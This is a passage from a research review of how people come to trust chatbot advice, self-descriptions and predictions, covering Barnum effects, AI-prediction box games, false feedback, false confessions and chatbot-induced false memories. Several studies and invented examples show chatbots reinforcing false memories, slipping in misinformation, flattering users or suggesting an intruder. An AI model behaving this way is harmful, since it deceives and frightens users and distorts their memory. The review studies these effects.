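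Participants in all three groups then became more willing to take the advice, and this willingness rose fastest in the group with profiles. They also came to rate the chatbot as more competent and to feel closer to it, and personalisation made no clear difference to either. Familiarity appears to matter more than what the chatbot knows about the user. By the end, participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking an acquaintance, a friend or an expert. Participants in the group with memory and the group with no personalisation had also become less comfortable asking people. All three groups used a chatbot for the five days, so some of these changes could have come from answering the same questions repeatedly.

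The researchers also tried to measure overreliance directly. After the last conversation, the AI suggested unusual uses for a household object, some of them impossible, and participants chose which to accept. People in the personalised groups accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than the others. That is reassuring, but participants could see for themselves when a suggestion wouldn't work.

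### Liking advice, reporting that one followed it, and acting on it

All but the last of these results depend on what people said about themselves. Other studies have asked whether people like or trust the adviser, or have observed what they do next. These studies often find a high score on one measure and no difference on another. *AI aversion or appreciation?*, a meta-analysis, likewise found that the preference for AI, where it existed, was stronger in attitudes than in behaviour.

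Whether people like AI advice depends a good deal on whether they know its source. Knowledge at Wharton describes a study in which judges compared advice from ChatGPT with advice from the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* ethics column, without knowing which was which. They preferred ChatGPT's advice 59.6% of the time. When people know the source, moral advice is among the areas where they are most suspicious of machines. University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* summarises four studies with over 2,600 participants, who trusted human moral advisers more than AI ones.

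Distrust of this kind may have little effect on what people conclude. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) gave participants everyday dilemmas between helping oneself and helping others. A language model wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that a human philosopher had written it. Participants rated the philosopher as more trustworthy, but the advice changed their judgements equally under either label.

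In a second study, participants first interacted with a real language model that the researchers had set up to give either good advice or inappropriate, rambling advice. They then saw its advice on the dilemmas. The model's earlier performance made no difference to how persuasive that advice was, although a bad record on the same kind of question should reduce an adviser's authority.

In a third study, Landes and colleagues varied the reasons given for advice. Advice with good reasons persuaded people no more than advice with none. People seemed to follow advice less when the reasons were patently absurd, though the researchers write only that bad reasons "may" undermine persuasion. *Justification optional*, an earlier experiment with 1,269 people, also found that people accepted advice with reasons no more readily than advice without them, whether they attributed it to a chatbot or to a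 human.

Landes and colleagues conclude that people assess each reply as it arrives and accept it if it seems good enough. This offers some protection against absurd moral arguments, which a reader can recognise without knowing anything about the author, but much less against unverifiable claims. For example, the statement that a colleague has been complaining about the user in private can sound reasonable and still have no basis.

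Maier and colleagues entered each participant in a lottery for £97 and had them decide in advance how much of the prize would go to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity. One group first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, another discussed it with a fellow participant, and a third decided without discussing it. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisers.

Participants rated the AI as much more trustworthy (Cohen's d = 0.92) and more rational (d = 0.98) than the human advisers. Landes and colleagues found the opposite, but they compared the machine with an imaginary philosopher and attributed exactly the same text to both. Maier's human advisers were strangers who wrote about 65 words each, while the AI wrote about 525 and gave more facts and reasons. People may well trust a philosopher more than a chatbot, and a chatbot more than a stranger who writes two or three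 sentences.

People's greater trust in the AI had no detectable effect on their donations. They gave an average of £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The amount people intended to give before the conversation strongly predicted the amount they gave afterwards.

This result does not rule out AI advice changing behaviour. When they recommended an amount, the AI and human advisers suggested nearly the same one, £36.70 and £35.90 respectively. The AI also affirmed what the participant was doing in 87% of its conversations, against 47% for the human advisers. When the researchers had the model make the decision itself, with no participant involved, it gave the entire £97 to charity all 20 times. Participants never received that advice, so the experiment doesn't show what they would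 have done if an adviser they trusted so much had pressed them to give everything away.

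## Why machine descriptions and predictions of oneself seem accurate

Most of the advice in those experiments concerned what to do or what number to guess. Chatbots also tell people what they are like and what they will do next. Users can be fooled by these claims, even though they usually know themselves better than a machine does. A description can fit someone well even if its source knows nothing about them, as a psychologist showed in a classroom in the 1940s.

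### One description for 39 students

*The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (Forer, 1949) describes an experiment on Forer's introductory psychology class. The students filled in a questionnaire about topics such as their hobbies, reading and ambitions, and a week later each of the 39 received a typed personality sketch with their name on it. Every sketch contained the same 13 statements, mostly taken from a newsstand astrology book. They included claims that the reader had a lot of unused ability and was disciplined on the outside but insecure inside.

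The students rated from 0 to 5 how well the sketch captured their basic characteristics, and 34 of the 39 gave it a 4 or 5. On average, they marked 10.2 of the 13 statements as true. When Forer then read out the first statement and asked who had something similar, every hand went up and the students started laughing.

Psychologists call this the Barnum effect, after the circus owner P. T. Barnum, who aimed to have a little something for everybody. People accept many such statements because they are true. *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment* (Dickson and Kelly, 1985) reviewed the later experiments and rejected the idea that people who accept these statements are simply gullible.

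People go wrong in what they conclude about the source. Of Forer's 39 students, 38 agreed that they tended to be critical of themselves. Suppose a test that worked would produce only true statements. This statement would then fit a student with a probability of 1 if the test worked, and about 38/39, or 0.97, if it didn't. The likelihood ratio is 1/0.97, or about 1.03, so a student who finds that the statement fits has almost no reason to think better of the test.

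Only 12 students agreed that some of their aspirations were unrealistic, so getting that right would be stronger evidence, with a ratio of about 3. Dickson and Kelly's example of a statement that hardly anyone would accept is "You have two eyes, one brown and one grey." If a stranger on the telephone got that right, it would be strong evidence that they had some information.

Forer thought readers miss this because nearly everyone has nearly every trait to some degree. People differ in how much of each trait they have, and his sketch gave no amounts.

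The students' opinion of the questionnaire hardly depended on how well the sketch fitted them. Thirteen gave the questionnaire full marks for revealing personality, though only two accepted all 13 statements in the sketch. The most critical student accepted just five statements and gave the sketch a 2, but still gave the questionnaire a 4. Forer concluded that once a description fits well enough, people accept it as a whole and also accept whatever produced it. If a chatbot describes a user well, the user could become more likely to believe later claims they cannot check, although Forer did not test whether acceptance carries over to later claims.

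### What makes a vague description convincing

In an invented example, a man tells a chatbot that he has just left a job in Leeds, and later asks what it has noticed about him. It replies, "You seem calm, but you go over things long after other people have let them go. Leaving Leeds took courage. You're generous, though you've learned not to show everyone everything, and no job has used all your abilities yet."

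Most of this would fit a majority of adults. The first sentence covers both calm people and worriers, and the remarks about caution and unused ability resemble two of Forer's statements. The only specific detail is Leeds, which the man supplied himself.

That detail still matters because it helps convince him that the description is about him. In a 1972 experiment by Snyder and Larson, people rated a general sketch as more accurate when the researchers said it was derived specifically for them than when they said it was generally true of people. Most of the later experiments that Dickson and Kelly reviewed found the same effect, though a few found only a weak trend. A chatbot can truthfully present its description as specific to the man, since it produces the reply from his own messages.

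People can often tell that such a description is generic if someone asks whether it is specific to them. In a 1977 experiment covered in the same review, Greene asked students whether a sketch described them as unique individuals. They recognised that it would fit their classmates equally well, but still rated it as accurate.

The chatbot's description is also flattering. In most experiments, people accepted favourable descriptions of themselves more readily than unfavourable ones. Vanity may not be the only reason, because changing "you're generous" to "you're selfish" also changes how many people the statement is true of, or at least how many believe it's true of them.

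Forer expected people to be more accepting in prestigious situations, but the evidence for that is weaker. Ulrich and colleagues found average accuracy ratings of 4.38 when a psychologist delivered the sketch and 4.05 when an inexperienced student did, and concluded that people accepted it equally readily from either. *Experimenter Prestige and Feedback Related to Acceptance of Genuine Personality Interpretations* (Bradley and Bradley, 1977) also found no effect of prestige. Whether a computer or a person had scored the test made no significant difference either.

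According to Dickson and Kelly, people accept unpleasant descriptions more readily from someone of high status. In 1984, Baillargeon and Danis tested whether a computer would have the same advantage and found that it did not. Their computer only produced a printout, though, so the result may not hold for a machine that can discuss its description with the user.

### Invented predictions about investing

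In *Super-Intelligence or Superstition?*, Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024) tested whether people would believe an AI's predictions about their own behaviour. The 238 participants gave the time and place of their birth, took a short personality test and played an investment game with $10,000 of virtual money. They then read three predictions about how they would invest in future, one supposedly based on astrology, one on their personality and one on an AI's analysis. In fact, the researchers had prepared the predictions in advance, without using the participants' answers.

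Half the participants read that they were rational investors who would do better than average, and the other half read that they were impulsive and would do worse. The predictions from the three sources were much the same apart from their introductions, which mentioned, for example, the Moon approaching Saturn for astrology or an AI sifting through "digital whispers".

Participants rated the predictions on seven-point scales, including for validity, which meant how convincing and accurate a prediction seemed. Predictions labeled as AI had an estimated validity score of 5.10 for a woman with a bachelor's degree who received a positive prediction. Those labeled as astrology scored 0.66 points lower, while those labeled as a personality test scored about the same as AI. Each participant rated all three versions, so some of the similarity might reflect a wish to be consistent.

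Participants rated the AI's reliability 0.91 points lower than the validity of the predictions it had supposedly made. Landes and colleagues similarly found that participants accepted moral advice with little regard for the adviser's record.

Negative predictions scored 1.19 points lower than positive ones, whatever the source. The estimate for a negative AI prediction is therefore about 3.9, just below the middle of the scale. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee, 2024), a thesis about the same participants, reports that positive predictions also scored higher for reliability, usefulness and personalisation.

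Participants may have found the positive prediction more accurate because many of them considered themselves careful with money. But the two predictions were nearly opposite and were assigned at random. If people had judged only by what they knew about themselves, a score of 5.1 for the positive prediction should have meant about 2.9 for the negative one. The actual score of 3.9 suggests that they gave some credit to whatever they read.

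Negative predictions scored lower, yet some people believe chatbots that tell them they are in danger. The average score for negative predictions was 3.9, so a good number of people may still have found them convincing. A threat may also be easier to accept than a criticism. Most people would rather not think of themselves as impulsive, but "they are watching you" doesn't imply any fault and may even suggest that the user is important. Somebody who is already frightened may find a threat more plausible than reassurance. These explanations are guesses, since Lee and colleagues did not test claims of this kind.

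### Giving up a dollar because of a prediction

In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) tested whether people would give up money because they thought an AI had predicted what they would do. Their four experiments, with 1,305 participants in total, were based on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from philosophy.

The participant sees two boxes, A and B, and can take both or only Box B. Box A contains $1. An AI has supposedly already predicted the participant's choice. Box B contains $3 if the AI predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it predicted that they would take both. The participant doesn't know the prediction when choosing, and the contents can no longer change.

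| | AI predicted "only Box B" | AI predicted "both boxes" |
|---|---|---|
| Participant takes only Box B | $3 | $0 |
| Participant takes both boxes | $4 | $1 |

The argument for taking both boxes is that it pays $1 more whether or not Box B contains $3. The contents of Box B are already fixed, so leaving Box A behind cannot change them. Philosophers call this a dominance argument because one option is better in every case.

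The argument for taking only Box B treats the choice as evidence of what the AI predicted. If the AI is usually right, people who take only Box B will usually find $3 in it, and people who take both will usually end up with $1. Suppose the AI is right with probability p, whichever option a person chooses. The average payoffs are then

only Box B: 3p

both boxes: 1 + 3(1 − p)

and taking only Box B pays more on average if p is above 2/3. Philosophers still disagree about which argument is right. In a survey cited in *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*, about 31% of them favoured taking one box and 40% favoured taking both.

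In the first experiment, 41 of 100 participants took only Box B when they thought an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 26 of 100 when a random picker wheel decided the contents. In the second experiment, with 601 participants, the share was 42% to 45% with an AI and 15% with a random device. Across both experiments, the supposed AI prediction multiplied the odds of taking only Box B by 3.39, though the share of people who did so rose by a smaller factor. Naito and Shirado calculate that these choices would reduce earnings by 10.7% if Box B was always full and by 42.9% if it was always empty, compared with everyone taking both boxes.

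One group in the second experiment first talked to a GPT-4.1 chatbot that the researchers had instructed to make people feel understood and predicted. The chatbot was told to ask about an expensive purchase and about luck and regret, describe the participant's personality, and finally tell them it knew what they would do next. This is close to a Barnum description, but it had no detectable effect on participants' choices. In this group, 42% took only Box B, compared with 45% of those who had just read that an AI was involved.

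On average, both groups thought the AI would predict their choice correctly about 62% or 63% of the time, although they had no information about its accuracy. For a random device, people estimated about 50%. Their higher estimate for the AI wasn't unreasonable, since a predictor that knew nothing about an individual could beat 50% by always naming the more popular choice.

Naito and Shirado do not call taking only Box B irrational, because the evidential argument supports it if a person trusts the predictor enough. The participants' estimates of the AI's accuracy only partly fit this explanation. With these payoffs, a person would have to believe the AI was right more than 67% of the time, and the average estimate was somewhat lower. People who took only Box B also gave about the same estimates as people who took both. Naito and Shirado suggest that the two groups differed in whether they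 treated their own choice as a sign of what the AI had predicted.

Some participants may have been confused. A few wrote that they expected the AI to predict the cautious choice of taking both boxes, so they took only Box B to outwit it. But if the AI had predicted that they would take both, Box B would be empty and they would earn nothing.

Older experiments also suggest that people may take only one box for reasons other than faith in the machine. In *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992), the psychologists Shafir and Tversky used a fictitious computer program as the predictor, and 65% of their 40 participants took only one box. They discuss such choices in terms of "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as though they could influence something already settled without quite believing that they can. In the first of two newer studies described in *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*,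 most participants took one box. Most took both in the second study, which did more to rule out the idea that a choice can affect an earlier prediction.

AI predictions were also less influential than those of human experts. In the third experiment, Naito and Shirado gave 303 people short stories with the same structure as the box task. In one, a company has already decided whether to hire you, based on a prediction of whether you will go to interviews elsewhere. Turning down another interview cannot change the decision. Without a prediction, people chose the option equivalent to taking only Box B in 10.6% of cases. The share rose to 26.7% when an AI had made the prediction and 36.6% when a human expert had. Some participants' comments suggested that they found a human expert more acceptable as the predictor. The choices were hypothetical, with no real interviews or money at stake.

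In these experiments and those of Lee and colleagues, the researchers told participants that an AI had made predictions about them, which was false but reasonable to believe. The results therefore show how much people assume an AI can know about them before they see any evidence of its accuracy. Many assume enough to find a ready-made prediction fairly convincing, and some may give up a dollar because of it.

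### Predictions that make themselves true

A prediction is self-fulfilling if it comes true because somebody made it. In their fourth experiment, Naito and Shirado had 201 people play the box game for five rounds and showed them the prediction and the result after each round. The AI always predicted that one group would take only Box B and that the other would take both boxes. Over the rounds, more of the second group took both, so the AI's accuracy across the two groups rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, although its predictions never changed. Anyone who saw only these figures might think the AI was learning about the participants.

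However, Box B was empty every time in the group that switched, so participants could have changed their choice because they learned which option paid more, without believing in the AI's insight.

Even so, 30.6% of that group took only Box B in the last round, twice the 15.3% who did so with a random device in the second experiment, though people in that comparison group made only one choice. Naito and Shirado describe this as an effect that survived five failed predictions in a row, but nobody had seen more than four results before the final choice, and the AI was wrong only when a participant took Box B alone, so people who took both boxes saw it succeed. The persistence is still surprising, because anyone who kept taking only Box B saw the AI fail and earned nothing each time.

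Descriptions might also be self-fulfilling. Dickson and Kelly report an experiment in which people read an astrological profile that described them as high or low in dominance and liking for change. On a later personality questionnaire, those described as high rated themselves higher on these traits. It isn't clear whether they also behaved differently. Bradley and Bradley found that personality feedback had no effect on people's attitudes to themselves.

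A real prediction can change people's behaviour without bringing it closer to what was predicted. In *Do Personalized AI Predictions Change Subsequent Decision-Outcomes?*, Gorny, Groos and Strobel (2024) trained a program on about 15,700 past decisions about how much of a sum of money to give to someone else. The program used basic demographic facts to predict whether a new participant would give away up to a quarter of the money, between a quarter and a half, or more than half. Seeing this prediction had no clear effect on how far people strayed from the predicted range. But people who saw it gave away less, an average of 31.5% of the money compared with 35.8% for those who saw no prediction.

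When they had seen the program's prediction, participants who especially dislike restrictions on their freedom were more inclined to give less than it predicted. Gorny and colleagues use the term "self-defying prophecy" for a prediction that becomes less accurate because people deliberately depart from it.

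## When machine feedback overrides a person's own feelings and memory

People can immediately check a claim about what they feel now, or did this morning, against their own experience, which they can't do with a prediction about how they will invest next month. Yet in several experiments, people changed their account of themselves to match false information.

### False heartbeats

In 1966, the psychologist Stuart Valins showed male undergraduates slides of nude women while playing sounds. The men believed they were hearing their own heartbeats through a microphone taped to the chest, but the sounds were a recording that sped up for five of the slides. They rated those slides as more attractive, even though Valins had told them to ignore the sounds. In this and similar experiments, such preferences lasted up to five weeks.

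One explanation is that a man who hears his heart speed up takes this as a sign that the picture affects him, then persuades himself by looking for its attractive features. Participants might also have guessed what the researcher wanted. Beck, Elliott and colleagues (1988) examined this possibility in four experiments in *False physiological feedback and emotion*. They found the effect even when the feedback lasted only five seconds, which earlier researchers had considered too short for anyone to search a picture for attractive features. They also found it in many variations where the usual explanation didn't seem to apply. Self-persuasion is therefore unlikely to fully explain the effect, and a change in the sound may simply make a picture stand out.

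False readings can make unpleasant things seem worse too. In *False autonomic feedback*, Parkinson and Colgan played a tone that rose in pitch during half of a series of animal pictures. They described the tone either as a measure of skin conductance, which increases with sweating, or as a neutral sound. Both pleasant and unpleasant pictures generally got stronger ratings when the tone rose.

Fear of a real object may be harder to change. Valins and Ray had used false heartbeats to convince people that pictures of snakes did not frighten them, hoping this would make them avoid snakes less. *Cognitive desensitization and avoidance behavior* repeated part of this work and added a group whose false heartbeats suggested that snakes did affect them. The groups did not differ significantly on any measure of fear.

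A false reading can also affect beliefs about the outside world. In *The Effects of False Physiological Feedback and Subject Relevance upon Belief Acceptance*, Beck and Davis (1982) gave smokers and nonsmokers false heart-rate feedback during an anti-smoking message. More intense feedback made people more likely to accept the message.

*On Being Told How We Feel* (2018) reports a survey of 188 people, many of whom expected automatic stress and emotion trackers to measure their feelings objectively. In a second study, sensor feedback influenced how people perceived their own emotions. Many people now wear heart-rate sensors on their wrists, but a pulse can rise because of anger, excitement or climbing stairs, so a device that reports "stress" has already interpreted the signal.

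### Sleep scores and genetic results

*Sham sleep feedback delivered via actigraphy biases daytime symptom reports* (2018) describes an experiment with 63 people who had insomnia. Each wore a watch that estimates sleep from movement. When they got up, 31 of them, chosen at random, received feedback from the watch that they had slept well, and the other 32 that they had slept badly, regardless of how they had slept.

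By the evening, people given false bad scores reported thinking less alertly (Cohen's d = 0.79) and feeling sleepier and more tired (d = 0.55) than those given false good scores. But the groups did not differ significantly on a computer test of vigilance (d = 0.12). Everyone received either a good or a bad score, so the comparison doesn't show whether the bad scores did harm or the good ones helped. Semler and Harvey (2005), in *Misperception of Sleep can Adversely Affect Daytime Functioning in Insomnia*, had already found a similar pattern in 22 people over three mornings.

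False genetic results affected the body as well. In *Learning one's genetic risk changes physiology independent of actual genetic risk* (2018), researchers tested people's genes but gave them randomly assigned results. They told some participants that they had a high-risk version of a gene related to obesity, and others that they had a protective one. In one experiment with 116 people, the reported result affected how long they could run and how their heart and lungs responded. In another with 107 people, it affected how full they felt after eating and their bodies' physical signs of fullness. The changes went in the direction of the reported result, and some were larger than the differences associated with the real gene. Someone who tires quickly after a high-risk result might reasonably think the test was right.

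Such effects may not last outside the laboratory. *Lifestyle Advice Combined with Personalized Estimates of Genetic or Phenotypic Risk* reports a trial in which 569 healthy adults in England received lifestyle advice, and some also received an estimate of their diabetes risk. After eight weeks, the estimates had made no significant difference to how much people moved. In *Effect of Knowledge of Personal Metabolic-Trait SNP Genotypes with Tailored Lifestyle Recommendations*, a trial of 53 overweight or obese young adults, genetic results with matching advice made no significant difference to weight after 6 or 18 months. Both trials gave people genuine results to motivate them, so they are only indirect evidence about the effects of false results.

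### Confessing to something one did not do

Kassin and Kiechel (1996), in *The Social Psychology of False Confessions*, showed that people can doubt even what they have just done, though they are more certain of that than of how tired they are. They gave 75 students a typing task on a computer and warned them not to touch the ALT key. After a minute they made the computer crash, and the experimenter accused the student of pressing the key. All the students were innocent, and at first they denied it.

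Some students had worked at a slow pace and others at a fast one. For half the conditions, a second person working for the researchers claimed to have seen the student hit the key. The researchers then asked the student to sign a confession. To find out whether students believed it, they had someone outside the room ask what had happened, and noted whether the student expressed guilt. Horselenberg, Merckelbach and Josephs (2003), in *Individual differences and false confessions*, give the results for each condition:

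| | Signed, no witness | Signed, false witness | Believed it, no witness | Believed it, false witness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow pace | 35% | 89% | 0% | 44% |
| Fast pace | 65% | 100% | 12% | 65% |

Typing fast made students less sure of what their fingers had done, but few believed the accusation for that reason alone. The witness's apparently definite report made a much larger difference, and belief was most common among students who had both typed fast and heard the report.

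Horselenberg and colleagues repeated the experiment with 34 students and told them confessing would cost them 80% of their fee. Even so, 82% signed, 42% told a stranger they were fully responsible, and 58% explained when, why or how they had pressed the key. The stranger had invited them to think about what could have happened, which may have encouraged these explanations.

In both experiments the false evidence came from a person. Nash and Wade (2008), in *Innocent But Proven Guilty*, used a video instead. They filmed students taking a quiz for fake money, in which a green tick meant taking money from the bank and a red cross meant paying it back. Before each student returned a few hours later, they edited a tick into a cross, so that the film seemed to show the student taking money after a wrong answer. They accused every student of doing this, but showed the film to only half of them and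 told the rest that it existed.

In the first experiment, 10 of the 15 students who saw the film fully believed that they had taken the money, as did 9 of the 15 who only heard about it. The second experiment used a less plausible accusation, that the student had taken the money three times. Of the 15 students who saw the film, 11 believed it. Of the 15 who only heard about the film, 2 believed it and another 7 thought they might have done it. One student who could not remember taking the money told the stranger, "I've looked at the video, and it's kind of quite clear."

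The groups were small, and every accusation mentioned a video, so Nash and Wade could not measure how much the accusation alone contributed. Their comparison is still useful for thinking about chatbots, because a chatbot that claims to have checked a log or a sensor resembles an experimenter who says there is a video but doesn't show it. In these experiments, saying there was a video was nearly as convincing as showing one when the accusation was plausible, but much less convincing when it wasn't.

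Outside the laboratory, false confessions have contributed to nearly 30% of the cases in which DNA evidence cleared someone convicted in the United States, according to *Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0* (Kassin, Cleary and colleagues, 2025). Many innocent people confess to escape pressure while knowing that they did nothing, so this figure doesn't measure false belief.

### Chatbots and false memories

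In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery. One group took a memory test immediately afterward. The others first answered 25 questions, five of them misleading. The questions came from a written survey, a scripted chatbot, or a chatbot that used a language model to respond to each answer. The researchers introduced both chatbots as police chatbots.

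One question was whether there was a security camera where the robbers dropped off their car, although the robbers had arrived on foot. If a participant said yes, the language model replied that they were correct and that the camera had probably recorded the vehicle. The researchers had instructed the model to agree with the participant's answer and reinforce it.

| Before the memory test | False memories on the five points, same day | One week later |
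|---|---|---|
| No questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot using a language model | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The scripted chatbot did not produce significantly more false memories than the survey, so being questioned by a chatbot did not in itself make people noticeably more suggestible. The responsive chatbot produced significantly more than either, which suggests that its agreement and invented details caused the increase. The gap between its users and the people who were asked no questions shrank from about 26 percentage points to 16 within a week, because the second group began to make more mistakes.

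A chatbot can have a similar effect when it slips falsehoods into a discussion. Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025), in *Slip Through the Chat*, had 180 people read an article. Those who then discussed it with a misleading chatbot had more false memories than those who read a misleading summary. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* reports that they also became less confident in their correct memories. The researchers tested only immediate recall.

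In a related experiment summarised by the MIT Media Lab, 200 people looked at images and later saw either the same images or altered versions. Those who saw AI-generated videos of AI-edited images had about twice as many false recollections as those who saw the original images again.

These are mostly errors of detail about something people had seen or read. Researchers have found it harder to make people remember an entire event that never happened. In the best-known attempt, from 1995, the psychologists Jacqueline Pickrell and Elizabeth Loftus, who also worked on the chatbot experiments, falsely told people that, according to their family, they had once got lost in a shopping mall as a child. When researchers repeated the study in 2023 with 123 people, they counted 35% as having a false memory, but only 14% said they remembered the event.

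Andrews and Brewin (2025), in *People Likely Aren't as Susceptible to False Memories as Researchers Thought*, reviewed the transcripts and concluded that only 5 people, not the original 43, could reasonably count as having a false memory. Half of the 43 had really been lost or had a similar experience, and they could tell it apart from the invented one. This is good evidence that people resist false memories of whole events. It is weaker evidence that they resist false interpretations, because someone can believe that a van they really saw was there to watch them without remembering anything that did not happen.

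### Why an outside reading can win

Nash and Wade explain their results with a model by the psychologists Giuliana Mazzoni and Irving Kirsch. People who hear a false claim about their past usually reject it at first because they can't remember the event. If something makes them doubt their memory, they turn to outside evidence to decide what happened. They can still reject the claim if they are confident they would have remembered the event.

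This would explain why the fast typists were easier to convince, and why an accusation of cheating three times needed a film to support it. It also fits a more recent experiment reported in *Psychologists implant false beliefs to understand how human memory fails* (Dolan, 2026), in which highly plausible events were much more likely to produce false beliefs, but only if people thought the event had happened once. People presumably expect to remember something that happened repeatedly.

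Relying on outside evidence is often sensible. Suppose a woman rates her sleep out of 100 and typically misses the true figure by 20 points, while a working tracker typically misses by 10. By the formula for weighing advice, she should give the tracker a weight of 400 / (400 + 100), or 0.8. If the tracker shows made-up numbers, she should give it a weight of zero. But a made-up 62 looks the same as a measured one, and either may seem more trustworthy than her vague feeling that she slept fairly well.

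After accepting a reading, a person may look for things that confirm it. The students who saw the doctored film suggested more reasons for their supposed mistake than those who only heard about it. Other evidence that people do this is weaker. Beck and colleagues found that false heartbeats had an effect even when people had little time to search a picture, and in the sleep experiment, bad scores did not significantly increase attention to sleep-related material (d = 0.20).

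### A noise at night

In an invented example, a woman who lives alone tells a chatbot that she heard a click near her window at two in the morning and that her heart is pounding. The chatbot replies, "A single metallic click at that hour is consistent with someone testing a latch." She heard a real sound but doesn't know what caused it. The chatbot has supplied a cause, and her pounding heart may now seem like a response to an intruder rather than to being woken suddenly.

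She stays awake and listens. Suppose her home makes 20 small noises on an ordinary night and she usually notices 2. Tonight she notices 15 because she is listening for them. She would have heard about as many if nobody was there, so the likelihood ratio for the increase is close to 1, even though the 13 extra noises may feel to her like signs of an intruder. If a delivery van passes the next morning, she may remember seeing one on Monday and decide it was the same van.

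In none of these experiments did researchers tell a frightened person that a chatbot had detected surveillance, so we don't know how often such a person would believe it. Participants also had better reason to believe a heart monitor or a sleep tracker, which normally has a sensor on the body, than she has to believe a chatbot's statement about her window. If she knows the chatbot cannot hear her home, she may dismiss the reply. But if it says it has checked her phone's microphone, she is in much the same position as the students who were told about a video they never saw.

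She may also forget where the idea came from. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) had 184 people develop ideas with and without a chatbot. A week later, participants misremembered which ideas they had produced with its help. The woman could likewise come to think she had recognised the sound of the latch herself, even though the saved conversation would show that she had only mentioned a click.

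## How confident wording and specific detail raise belief

The chatbot's reply about the latch was specific and sounded like it came from someone who knows about burglaries. We tend to believe those who speak confidently and in detail, which is often sensible when the speaker is a person.

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, ran three experiments in which college students evaluated two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chance that each of several stocks would rise. One adviser's estimates roughly matched how often he was right, while the other's were more extreme than his results justified. If two advisers pick the same stocks and 70% of them rise, the one who says "95%" each time knows no more than the one who says "70%". The students still tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. Wake Forest University (2001), apparently describing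 the same experiments, reported that two thirds of the students would rather hire him.

The students also thought that he knew more, and in the third experiment his confidence affected how many of his judgements they believed had been correct. Price and Stone call this rule of thumb the confidence heuristic. It works when people sound surer about things they know. If a colleague sounds sure 80% of the time when she is right and 20% of the time when she is wrong, her sounding sure has a likelihood ratio of 4. If she always sounds sure, the ratio is 1 and her tone is no evidence of whether she is right.

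*When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that reflective thinkers considered moderately confident advisers more expert than highly confident ones, unless there were signs that the outcome was nearly certain. Advisers also seemed more expert if their confidence varied from one prediction to the next.

### When the confident speaker is wrong

In two experiments, Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) found that a mistake hurt witnesses' credibility more when they had been confident about it (*Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*). In one of these, described in The Psychologist, people judged two witnesses to a car accident and at first found the confident one more credible. This reversed when they learned that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney later had people choose between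 two opposing witnesses and found that credibility depended on calibration, meaning whether a witness's confidence matched their accuracy.

This protects listeners only if they find out about the mistake. In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) tested what happens when they don't. In their second experiment, 377 people guessed the weights of five strangers from head-and-shoulders photographs, then saw an adviser's estimate and could change their own. Some advisers were about 95% confident and others about 30%. Some were right all five times and others wrong all five times.

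When participants learned after each photograph whether the adviser had been right, they gave the confident but inaccurate advisers the lowest credibility ratings, 2.39 out of 5 compared with 2.98 for the unconfident inaccurate ones. Without feedback, the advisers' accuracy made no difference, and participants moved 93% of the way toward a confident adviser's estimate and 60% of the way toward an unconfident one's.

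A third group could buy feedback for one lottery ticket per photograph. In this group, 53% of people with an unconfident adviser bought feedback at least once, compared with 35% of people with a confident one. The adviser's confidence therefore made people less likely to buy the feedback, which was their only way to find out whether that confidence was justified.

Feedback made people rate overconfident advisers worse, but they didn't follow them significantly less than equally inaccurate advisers who were unconfident. In the first experiment, people still moved about halfway toward the estimates of advisers who had just been wrong five times in a row. But the researchers had told participants that the advisers had seen full-body photographs, which gave them some reason to keep listening.

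### What a chatbot's confidence is worth

A chatbot's confident wording could be useful evidence if its confident answers were more often correct. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, gave three language models from 2024 the same 7,494 multiple-choice questions in five languages, and prompted them to include a phrase saying how sure they were. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when it used strong phrases, such as "I am 100% sure". Two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 were about equally accurate whatever phrase they used, and the smaller one was wrong 49% of the time when it used a strong phrase.

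Newer models still use phrases such as "I think" and "perhaps" inconsistently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They had each model answer the same question repeatedly and treated it as confident if the new answers didn't contradict the first. They then calculated each model's average confidence when it used each phrase, so a model could use "perhaps" differently from people and still count as consistent.

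Liu and Cohan used the average confidence associated with each phrase to predict GPT-5's confidence. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error was 0.11 within one kind of task and 0.26 when they applied the averages from one task to a different one. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the errors were 0.08 and 0.12. Across the models, different phrases also tended to have similar averages, so a reader could learn little about a model's confidence from whether it wrote "probably" or "possibly".

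Numbers may express confidence better than phrases do. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash to give a confidence score with each answer to 99 trivia questions. If you picked one right and one wrong answer at random, the right one would have the higher score about 94% of the time for Claude and 96% for DeepSeek. These figures are high but rough, because the models made only eight and nine mistakes. Rewording the request for a score also moved the scores of 4% to 9% of the answers across a threshold of 0.8.

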